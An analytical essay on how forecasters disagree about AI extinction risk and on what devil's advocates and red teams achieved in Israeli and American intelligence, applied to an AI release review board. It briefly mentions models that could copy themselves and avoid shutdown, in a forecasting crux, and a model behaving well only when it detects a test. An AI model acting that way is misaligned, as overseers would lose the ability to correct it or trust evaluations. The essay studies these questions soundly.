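The institute then ran an adversarial collaboration that answered most of these complaints. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants spent April and May 2023 on AI alone. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants, whom the institute expected to give estimates above 10%, were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The institute found many of them through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

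Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side. On the calls they summarised each other's views, then looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. Staff moderated most of the calls and stepped in when forum threads turned combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

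The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about five percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned participants lowered their estimates.

Much of that change probably had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument from the project, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The study had no comparison group that followed the news but skipped the discussion, so it cannot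 show how much the arguments contributed.

An assigned advocate has far less time than these participants had, and she may not believe her case. If a board's members have already thought hard about a large question, such as whether AI will escape human control this century, she probably won't change their estimates much. She may do better on a narrow question. When the lawyer points out that the standard tests did not cover a model's new ability, her colleagues can check that claim the same afternoon.

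### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues first examined whether the two sides disagreed because they had misunderstood each other. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on both sides. The concerned participants' list of sceptical arguments largely matched the sceptics' own: that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics described the concerned side's arguments nearly as accurately. However, a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first point on the concerned side's own list, that survival would require many things to go right. Some participants also said that the other side had misunderstood them. Misunderstanding was therefore not the main cause of the disagreement, but it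 may have contributed.

The two sides also did not disagree mainly about the next few years. The researchers collected forecasts on more than 30 events that might happen by 2030, and no single event accounted for more than about 5% to 10% of the disagreement.

They disagreed much more about what would happen later and how soon. Both sides expected AI to outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant areas of thought by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics thought that many important tasks might still require people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide against using the most powerful systems.

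At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being falling below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Median chance of a severe outcome from AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
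| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The rows do not add up exactly because each is the median of a separate set of answers. In the bottom row the two sides look surprisingly close, and several sceptics objected to the idea that they were unconcerned. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. But some of the agreement comes from grouping very different outcomes together. The sceptics' median for the chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, while the other side's was 12%.

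The last explanation was that the two sides reason differently about the future in general. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. One concerned participant described a related difference in how people set up the calculation, and some invented numbers show how much it matters. Suppose extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of extinction is then

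0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2%

Now suppose that survival requires five things to go right, each with a 90% chance. The chance of extinction is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

No single number in either calculation looks extreme, and the arithmetic is correct in both. The two people disagree about which list describes the world. If the case for release is that five safeguards would all have to fail before anyone came to harm, a review board could ask its devil's advocate to list everything that must go right for the release to be safe. The board could then look for the step at which the two lists conflict.

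### How much a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger disputed question. People often name cruxes loosely in arguments, but Rosenberg and colleagues measured them. For each candidate event C, participants estimated the chance that C would happen by 2030 and the chance of an existential catastrophe, U, if it did. The researchers then worked out the chance of catastrophe if C did not happen, because a consistent forecaster's numbers must satisfy

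P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U if not C)

The best cruxes are both informative and reasonably likely, so an alarming event can still be a poor crux if it is very unlikely. The median sceptic would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI systems killed people in two separate incidents, the second worse than the first, but gave this only about a 0.2% chance.

One of the strongest asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would reach a particular conclusion by the end of 2030. It would have to conclude that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down when operating "in the wild". The report works through the answers of a sceptic and a concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

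| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If the testers find these abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree by more than they do now. If they don't, the two will disagree by less. To weigh these possibilities, the researchers needed one probability for the pair, and they took the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Blake's odds are 15 to 85, or 0.176, and Yael's are 31.5 to 68.5, or 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of about 22.2%. The expected gap in 2030 is then

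0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

This is one point less than today's gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report the reduction as 1.2 points, or 5.35%. They measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and seem to have applied the resulting percentage to the 22.7 points.

Even this small reduction depends on whose probability of the dangerous finding is right. The expected gap falls to 20.9 points if Blake's 15% is right, but stays at 22.7 if Yael's 31.5% is right, because Yael can't consistently expect to become less worried on average. Anyone who expects that should lower their estimate now. The crux therefore brings the pair together only to the extent that Yael's 31.5% is too high. The same constraint means that the median sceptic, at 0.1%, can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later rising to 1%, since a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

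Although this crux was small, it did better than the alternatives and was the best one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The median person on each side said that the answers to several popular questions would not change their estimate at all, including whether AI would speed up American economic growth by 2030 and whether the government would require tests before release.

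Apart from a question about economic growth up to 2070, the most informative question for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic would not change their own estimate whatever the researchers did. If the researchers did not become less worried, which both sides thought likely, the concerned participants would become more worried, so the question about them would probably widen the disagreement.

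A review board could estimate in an afternoon how much answering each of its key questions would help resolve a disagreement. Before the board orders a test of the model's filters, the engineer and the head of security could each write down how likely the filters are to fail and how much harm they would expect after a pass or a failure. If neither person's estimate of harm would change with the result, the test won't settle their disagreement. An assigned advocate can suggest questions, but she can't provide these estimates for a view she doesn't hold.

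### How accurate the forecasts were

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to AI's actual results on three language model tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

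| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. This is evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, but it is weaker than four independent successes would be, because the same advances in language models led to all four outcomes. Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on some climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Perhaps experts expect fast progress in their own fields, which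 happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of tournament participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two very simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend.

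These results don't settle who was right about extinction, because the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. That is disappointing but not very surprising, since the sceptics in the later study already expected powerful AI this century and mostly doubted that it would kill everyone. Forecasters can be right or wrong about extinction however well they predict a model's exam results.

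The most useful result for a board may be that the median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Errors in different directions partly cancel, which is also why averaging a person's first estimate with a contrary second one can improve on the first. So a board should probably collect every member's estimate and take the median, whether or not it also appoints an advocate. The median won't help much with an error that everyone shares, though, and nearly everyone in 2022 expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. An advocate would be most valuable for finding shared errors like this, if she could.

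A newer project follows the same kind of forecasters over time. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts were far more conservative than warnings from AI company leaders that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is imminent.

About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If the two halves are equal, an expert who gave every colleague's view as much weight as their own would have a spread of possible outcomes about 1.4 times as wide (the square root of two). Most people on a review board could make a similar adjustment after seeing their colleagues' estimates, without anyone having to argue. The panel's eighth round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters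 Update Their AI Timelines*, was the first to repeat an earlier question, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating questions can show whether experts' forecasts converge as events unfold.

### A public event at Harvard

People who are new to the subject seem to change their views much more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, one of the five alignment researchers in the crux above, spoke for about 13 minutes on why he expects advanced AI to cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

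Of roughly 180 people there, 89 answered the survey both before and after. They chose from seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average answer, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, but 29 chose a higher range the second time and 6 chose a lower one.

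| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The trend across the table is fairly clear, but the bottom row is weak evidence that the talk reassured experts, since it reflects two people. Even if experts were as likely to move up as the group above them, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did.

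Kestin acted much like an assigned devil's advocate, putting objections to the speaker whether or not he shared them. The audience still moved towards the speaker's view. It might have moved further without the objections, but there was no second event without a challenger for comparison. The speaker and the moderator also ran the study, and some listeners may have felt they ought to report more worry after a talk like this, though the survey was anonymous.

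The study also does not show that anyone's judgment improved. Before the event, people's estimates did not depend on how familiar they were with the subject. Afterwards, those who knew less tended to give higher estimates. Confidence rose most among people who had been least familiar with the subject, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign of greater clarity. It could equally be the effect of newcomers hearing a fluent speaker argue one side for the first time. A board with a member who is new to AI risk should be careful about letting her hear an advocate's case before she has seen the evidence for the other side.

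### Entrenchment or reasonable disagreement

The experts at Harvard who did not change their estimates, and the forecasters who kept theirs for months, had mostly heard the arguments before. They may have been entrenched, but hearing an argument again is not a reason to change an estimate that already accounts for it.

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* recounts Robert Aumann's proof that rational people with identical prior beliefs must reach identical estimates if their estimates and rationality are common knowledge among them. It also notes the main objection, that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. The proof doesn't rule out lasting disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned participants, who plainly started with different priors and didn't trust each other's reasoning.

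People with different priors can move further apart even when they reason perfectly about the same evidence. Suppose both sides learn something that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. By Bayes' rule, each should double their odds, which moves a sceptic from 0.1% to 0.2% and a concerned participant from 25% to 40%. The gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to about 40. To bring the sceptic to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 250 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. The failure to converge therefore does not by itself prove that anyone was stubborn.

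Karger and colleagues nevertheless lean towards the explanation that forecasters looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when a question was so distant that they would never be proved wrong. They report that people who were very worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. This fits their explanation, but people who sincerely expected AI to be safe for ten years and deadly in thirty would make the same forecasts. The same people also overestimated how worried others were about the long run, which is harder to explain by sincere belief. This shows that they misjudged their colleagues, but not necessarily AI.

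Readers of the institute's summary argued about whether the failure to persuade the sceptics was itself evidence against the case for AI risk. One held that if a complicated argument fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it is probably a bad argument, especially since its supporters may enjoy believing that they are saving the world. Another had already pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who expects things to go on as usual. The accuracy results, which came out later, weaken the first reader's case, because superforecasters were no more accurate than experts overall and less accurate on AI progress. Their doubts deserve weight, but a good record on elections and wars doesn't qualify them to settle this question.

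Adversarial collaborations in other fields more often change people's views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Some credited studies they had run with their opponents, which showed when each side's idea held. The AI forecasters could only argue, because most of the events they had picked as tests were still years away.

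Those events will eventually test entrenchment better than the movement of the medians does. Yael's forecasts imply an estimate of 19.4% if testers do not find the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030. If they don't, and Yael still says 22.9% but has no other bad news to point to, that will look like entrenchment by the standard of Yael's earlier numbers. A review board can check for entrenchment sooner. For example, the head of security might write that a failed filter test would raise her estimate from 5% to 15%. If the test fails the following week and she is still at 5%, her colleagues can ask why.

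## Devil's advocates and red teams in intelligence services

Intelligence services have used assigned critics on problems that resemble AI risk in some ways. The events they fear are rare and severe, the evidence is incomplete, and a wrong consensus can last for years before anything tests it. But the services keep most of their assessments secret, so outsiders can check very little of the critics' record. Israel's military intelligence has had a devil's advocate for about fifty years. Before Hamas attacked in October 2023, the officer in that role had reportedly warned leaders of a confrontation with the group, but they did not change their minds.

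### The surprise of 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Israeli analysts had believed that Egypt would go to war only to regain all the territory it had lost in 1967. Since Egypt lacked the means to do that, they concluded that it would not attack. *Israel's Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023* (Wagner, 2024) describes how this "conception" led them to discount evidence that Egypt was preparing an offensive. American analysts made much the same mistake. In a bulletin dated the day of the attack, the CIA judged that a military initiative made "little sense" for Egypt and would be "suicidal" for Syria's president.

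Israel had sincere dissent. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, writes that Zvi Zamir, the head of the foreign intelligence service Mossad, gave the government a correct warning that it did not heed. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed the failure largely on the dominance of Aman, the army's intelligence directorate, over national assessments. It recommended an intelligence adviser for the prime minister, a stronger research unit in the foreign ministry and an analysis unit in Mossad, and wanted Aman to concentrate on military questions. Most of these changes did not become established, according to Roll.

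Aman's new control department did last. Israelis also call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning "on the contrary". According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs, a Dutch university's blog, the agency's slogan is "Freedom of opinion, discipline in action." The department may have survived partly because it posed so little threat to Aman. The critics it employed worked inside Aman, which continued to produce the main national assessment.

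### What the control department did

In 2023, three Israeli writers with intelligence experience published a history of the department that draws on internal documents. *Intelligence Supervision*, a review from the Israeli research institute INSS, summarises their account. The department's founding idea was to "shock, upset, shake, and destabilize", which strained its relations with the analysts it criticised. It also had far fewer people than the research division, so its staff could not read everything and sometimes missed what analysts had already said or done. The writers recommend more dialogue with analysts, which makes analysts less likely to take criticism personally.

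They also found that many assessments were hard to attack because they mixed several arguments together or did not make clear how firmly the analysts held them. A review board could have the same problem. If the board writes only that a model's risk is "acceptable", the lawyer has no definite claim to dispute. A statement that the filters stop 95% of a certain kind of misuse would be much easier for her to challenge.

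Former senior officials of the department each discuss one case in the book:

- the army's unilateral withdrawal from Lebanon in May 2000
- the discovery during the 2006 Lebanon war that the militant group Hezbollah had a C-802 cruise missile
- the discovery of a nuclear reactor in Syria
- the Arab Spring

The review calls the missile and the Arab Spring surprises, so anything the department wrote about them beforehand evidently didn't prepare Israel for them. The department's study of the Lebanon withdrawal went beyond predicting an enemy's behaviour and dealt with a policy decision and its implications. Advice on policy is harder to score because nobody can observe what would have happened if the army had stayed. The review does not report that the department changed the prevailing assessment in any of the four cases.

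Wagner cites a 2018 study by Eyal Pascovich as evidence that the department has improved decisions, and Leiden Security and Global Affairs refers to several instances in which the department's contrary opinion mattered. But there is no public count of the challenges that changed nothing or made a sound assessment worse.

Under the book's standard, the department succeeds if it encourages competition over how to interpret the evidence, whether or not its assessments turn out to be right. That competition may well sharpen analysts' thinking, but the standard makes the department almost impossible to fault. Even a critic who repeatedly talked leaders out of correct judgments could count as a success.

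The writers also report that the department was most effective when the head of Aman trusted its chief. This is plausible, but it rests on their own judgment of effectiveness, and a chief who did good work would presumably have earned more trust. It also means that the critic's influence depended on the goodwill of the person in charge of the assessments being criticized.

### The warnings before October 2023

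On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border, killed more than a thousand people in Israel and took more than 200 hostages. Israeli leaders had believed that Hamas wanted quiet and that the threat of retaliation deterred it. In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026) argues that groupthink and contempt for the enemy had returned even though Israel had spent decades studying the surprise attack of 1973.

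Much of what the public knows about the control department's role comes from Israeli television. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report based on a letter that the department's head wrote on 3 December, two months after the attack. According to the letter, the head warned military and political decision-makers in writing on 21 and 26 September that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and Hamas's rival, the Palestinian Authority, was recovering. The head made the same case in a speech at Aman's annual strategic assessment on the 26th and at a debate before Aman's chief on the 27th.

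The warning was right that Hamas did not want quiet, but Wagner reports that it mentioned likely shootings and kidnapping attempts, and nothing on the scale of 7 October. A leader who fully believed it might have put more guards on the border and still been unprepared for an invasion.

Accounts of the department's size also conflict, though all agree that it was tiny. An Aman officer told Channel 12 that it was really a single officer without the resources for in-depth research. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes one civilian and a few reservists. *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures*, an All Israel News article relaying Army Radio, reports two officers who had authority to challenge only the research division.

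| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Aman wrongly assumed that Hamas was deterred | The army's own review, partly published in early 2025 |
| Aman had contrary evidence but did not use it to challenge that assumption | The same review |
| The department's head gave four warnings in September | The head's later letter, reported by Channel 12 |
| The warnings concerned shootings and kidnappings | Channel 12, as cited by Wagner |
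| The department had only one or two full-time staff | Channel 12 and Army Radio, with differing details |

The first two findings are more credible because they come from an organisation admitting its own failure. The other claims are weaker. The department's head had an obvious interest in being remembered as the person who warned, although the September notes apparently reached many people who could contradict a false account. Wagner thinks the leaked information about Aman is probably genuine, but suspects that someone chose it to keep attention on the army instead of the politicians. An independent inquiry could examine the notes, but Helm (2026) reported in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that Israel was still waiting for a state commission three years after the attack.

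Sincere dissenters fared no better than the assigned one. Hanauer and Connell, drawing on press reports, describe how a non-commissioned officer known as V. warned her superiors that Hamas was practising a large attack, using a plan Israel had captured, and had forces ready to carry it out. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." Soldiers who watched the border reported people studying the fence with maps and digging holes beside it. One commander threatened a soldier with a court martial if she kept talking about "nonsense".

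The experiments that favour sincere dissent mostly used people of roughly equal rank, but V. and the border soldiers were junior to everyone they had to persuade. The control department's head could reach the country's leaders, but Wagner notes that it is unclear whether the head had current access to what V. and the border soldiers were finding. If not, the situation resembled a hidden profile, because the advocate could give leaders a general argument about Hamas's motives while V., who had the attack plan, could not get past her superiors. An advocate with the authority to collect junior staff's evidence and present it to leaders might have made a much stronger case.

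A larger department still might not have been enough, because the directorate's chief, Aharon Haliva, tended to resist opinions that went against his own, according to the Aman officer who spoke to Channel 12. Hanauer and Connell also doubt that a larger department would have persuaded leaders so attached to their view of Hamas.

Aman has since strengthened the department anyway. Milshtein (2025), in *The operation in Gaza required immediate foresight*, reports that Aman's chief made the department an autonomous brigade with powers beyond research and assessment. All Israel News adds that its authority now covers all of Aman's units and that its head is to become a brigadier general, equal in rank to the directorate's other senior officers. According to Israel National News, Aman officials say that preventing the next failure also requires being willing to listen to junior soldiers who challenge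 prevailing assumptions. The rank may lead others to take the department more seriously, but there is no public evidence yet that the changes have improved an assessment.

### Why the CIA's plan stalled

Marchio recounts that the 1973 war also led the United States to consider a permanent devil's advocate. Three weeks after it began, CIA director William Colby told Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, that the agencies had to build "an automatic challenge" to the consensus into their analysis. Staff soon predicted in a memo that everyone would want such a mechanism but would quarrel over the details.

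General Daniel Graham, who oversaw the effort, began by experimenting. In January 1974, one of his staff played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts from across the agencies, and in May another advocate challenged a paper on Soviet détente policy. Graham's staff then spent much of the year on a formal proposal. They considered options ranging from a single temporary challenger to a new office as large as the one that managed all the national estimates, the agencies' joint assessments for policymakers.

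Most of the managers and former managers the staff interviewed opposed making the devil's advocate a permanent institution. Some thought disagreement belonged among the analysts, early in the drafting. Others worried about tight deadlines, or expected an advocate to take increasingly extreme positions because everyone knew it was an act. The staff also observed that the options managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have a real effect. Since the study relied mainly on the people whose work an advocate would have challenged, its results were probably biased towards the status quo.

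Richard Shryock, who had led the inquiry into the 1973 failure, still saw a use for a challenger. He thought analysts suffered from preconceptions, from colleagues who reinforced a shared view, and from constant attention to the latest reports, so a challenger needed a different perspective more than expert knowledge. George Carver, who managed the officers responsible for national estimates, objected in a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy" that majorities are only sometimes wrong. He accepted that near-unanimous papers and papers on vital interests needed special care, but thought his own officers could provide it.

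In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, proposed a compromise. Carver's office would appoint an advocate only for papers that were unusually important, made clearly controversial judgments, or could do serious damage if they were wrong. The advocate would be a senior officer who followed the paper from beginning to end, sought out other dissenters and, in the gravest cases, helped prepare a written report for the director. This would have given the advocate a way to bring hidden disagreement to the director's attention. Marchio found no record that Colby ever acted on the proposal.

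In 1982, eight years after Graham's first experiment, a panel of senior reviewers in American intelligence reported that devil's advocacy had a mixed record but could still be valuable. The panel, set up in 1977 partly to act as devil's advocates, recommended trying the technique on one or two subjects.

### Team A and Team B

A more famous American exercise used people who sincerely disagreed with the CIA. In 1976 an advisory board to the president won approval for outside teams to assess Soviet strategic forces using the same intelligence as the agencies' own analysts. The analysts were called Team A and the outsiders Team B. They produced competing assessments of Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives.

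The teams on air defences and missile accuracy worked together constructively and attracted little attention. The team on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, wrote a long polemic against the CIA's analysts, which somebody leaked. The report also overstated Soviet strength. Anne Cahn, who later wrote a history of the exercise, noted that the team expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the actual number was 235. The team also lacked evidence of an advanced Soviet system for detecting submarines, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway.

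That reasoning is especially dangerous for anyone looking for hidden threats. If finding a weapon confirms the threat and not finding it suggests good concealment, no search can reassure the searcher. A critic of an AI model could make the same mistake by treating bad behaviour in tests as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof that the model is hiding something. A model might behave well only because it detects the test, but the critic should say in advance what evidence would count against that explanation.

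Team B's members did not have to pretend to disagree, which is the usual objection to assigned advocates. But the organisers had mostly chosen people who already thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. A second outside group that suspected the threat was exaggerated would have made the test fairer. In 2005, the presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction said it wanted contrarian groups with a licence to be "troublesome", but that taking a harder line was not enough to make an analysis contrarian.

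Richards Heuer, a veteran CIA analyst, remembered Team A/Team B as "entrenched warfare between long-term adversaries". The exercises on air defences and missile accuracy were calmer, which suggests that competition itself was not the problem. Their questions were narrower and more technical, and the teams could compare their reasoning on particular measurements. The teams could not test arguments about what Soviet leaders ultimately wanted in this way, and those arguments mattered far more to American politics.

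### The Red Cell and the search for bin Laden

Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, CIA director George Tenet ordered the creation of a "red cell" to think unconventionally about the full range of issues the agency analysed. Its memos were meant to provoke thought rather than to be authoritative. In March 2003, for instance, the cell wrote about what might happen if Saddam Hussein accepted exile. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the American military, created its own devil's advocate in the same period.

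The Red Cell didn't have to follow the official line, which made it easier to explore unlikely possibilities but also made its memos easier to set aside. It had existed for about a year when the agencies wrongly concluded in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Leaders may never have asked the cell to challenge that judgment, so the error doesn't prove it was useless, but it does show that having a contrarian unit doesn't guarantee that anyone will test an organisation's most important assumption.

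Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden, officials tested the judgment that he was at the target site. The CIA had traced one of his couriers to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but nobody had positively identified bin Laden there. According to later accounts by journalists and participants, the CIA's lead analyst was about 95% sure that he was in the compound, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put the chance at 60%. Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center, asked a small group that had not worked on the case to look for other explanations. One member's estimate was as low as 40%. President Obama said the odds were really about 50–50 and ordered the raid, which found bin Laden there.

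Leiter's group was a red team rather than a set of devil's advocates, because its members could report what they believed. The 40% estimate was therefore evidence in itself, unlike an assigned advocate's objection.

The estimates of 95%, 60% and 40% could also be combined into an average of 65%. Since bin Laden was there, that average has a Brier score of (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225, which is better than the average of the three separate scores, about 0.174. For any set of estimates, the Brier score of the average is never worse than the average of the individual scores, whether or not the event happens. So a leader who doesn't know which adviser to trust can usually do better by averaging their estimates than by picking one at random.

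Morell told the president that people's estimates differed mainly because of their experience, since those who had lived through the mistake about Iraqi weapons were more cautious. The result of one raid can't show whether they were too cautious or whether the 95% estimate was the best one.

### What the evaluations found

Devil's advocacy is one of several structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for exposing assumptions and considering alternatives. American agencies teach these techniques widely. Hanauer and Connell suggest that devil's advocacy, war games and other techniques could have helped Aman question its view of Hamas. Researchers have found much less evidence that the techniques improve accuracy than this enthusiasm suggests.

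Stephen Coulthart's *An Evidence-Based Evaluation of 12 Core Structured Analytic Techniques* (2017) reviewed existing research on techniques including devil's advocacy and Team A/Team B. It gives some support to the idea that organised conflict improves analysis. But the devil's advocacy research it reviewed came largely from experiments with students and managers, such as those using business cases, and not from trials on intelligence assessments, so the review adds little independent evidence to those experiments.

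In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND Corporation report, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) examined actual intelligence products. Hanauer and Connell report that the RAND researchers found that products using the techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes and implications than others did. This finding concerns the techniques as a group, and considering more outcomes does not necessarily make the probabilities assigned to them accurate. Analysts may also have used the techniques on questions that already had more possible outcomes.

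Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) raised a more basic objection in *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence*. The techniques usually target a bias in one direction, such as overconfidence, although people can also be underconfident. Unless an agency measures accuracy, it can't tell whether a technique has corrected the original bias or caused the opposite one. Devil's advocacy has the same problem, since the role includes no rule for how far a board should revise its judgment. Chang and colleagues concluded that nobody had tested the techniques well enough to know when they help and when they do harm.

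Wagner, who teaches the techniques, is more positive. He changed his mind after watching students use them to question their assumptions and record their reasoning. An agency could use such a record to find out later where an assessment went wrong. His classroom experience is weaker evidence that the techniques make assessments more accurate.

### Why the cases can mislead

The public learns about devil's advocates mainly after disasters. If a critic persuades an agency to correct an assessment, the agency may keep the episode secret. If the correction leads to precautions and the enemy calls off an attack, the warning may look like a false alarm. These successes are missing from the record, and so are most of the bad challenges that leaders rejected.

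A disaster is therefore weak evidence that an advocate was useless. Suppose that a country has a 4% chance each year of a catastrophic surprise, and that a control department cuts this to 2%. The chance of at least one surprise in fifty years would still be

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

compared with about 87% without the department. Halving the risk would be a great achievement, yet most countries that managed it would still suffer a surprise. The same numbers make a quiet period hard to interpret. Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, could write that Israel had had no recent failure comparable to the 11 September attacks or the mistake about Iraqi weapons. It may have had good intelligence, or simply been lucky.

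A correct warning is also weak evidence if the unit is always warning. If the chance of an attack is 1% in any month, an advocate who predicts one every month for ten years has about a 70% chance of being right at least once. People would remember the correct prediction, although the warnings contained no information about timing. To judge the control department's warnings in September 2023, one would need to know how often it had predicted a confrontation before.

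### What critics need from leaders

Despite these limits, the problems are fairly consistent across the cases. A critic needs access to decision-makers, which the Israeli department apparently had, since its warnings went to the top. But a critic also needs access to the underlying evidence and to the junior people who produce it. The review board's lawyer should be able to question the engineers who ran the tests, including those who disagree with the summary their manager sent to the board.

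One or two people can't examine every assessment in detail. Their standing also matters, because colleagues may treat a critic with no career prospects as a formality. Aman addressed this by promoting its critic to brigadier general, and an AI company could address it by choosing a review team leader whose career does not depend on the managers under review. However, it is less certain that the lessons about rank apply to a company, because Aman works in secrecy within a military hierarchy, while in a company the lawyer may be able to speak to the chief executive directly.

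Practitioners disagree about when to use a critic. Officials interviewed for a CIA study in 1977 wanted to limit devil's advocacy to important questions with real uncertainty and debate. A US Army handbook that Hanauer and Connell cite recommends it when analysts seem unanimous on a critical issue. A shared mistake is hardest to notice when everyone agrees, but in the experiment by Greitemeyer and colleagues on losing investments, devil's advocacy helped only when a group already contained real disagreement. Wilson's plan avoids choosing between unanimity and disagreement by also considering how much damage a mistake could do. Using critics selectively also helps because listeners soon discount an objection they hear every time.

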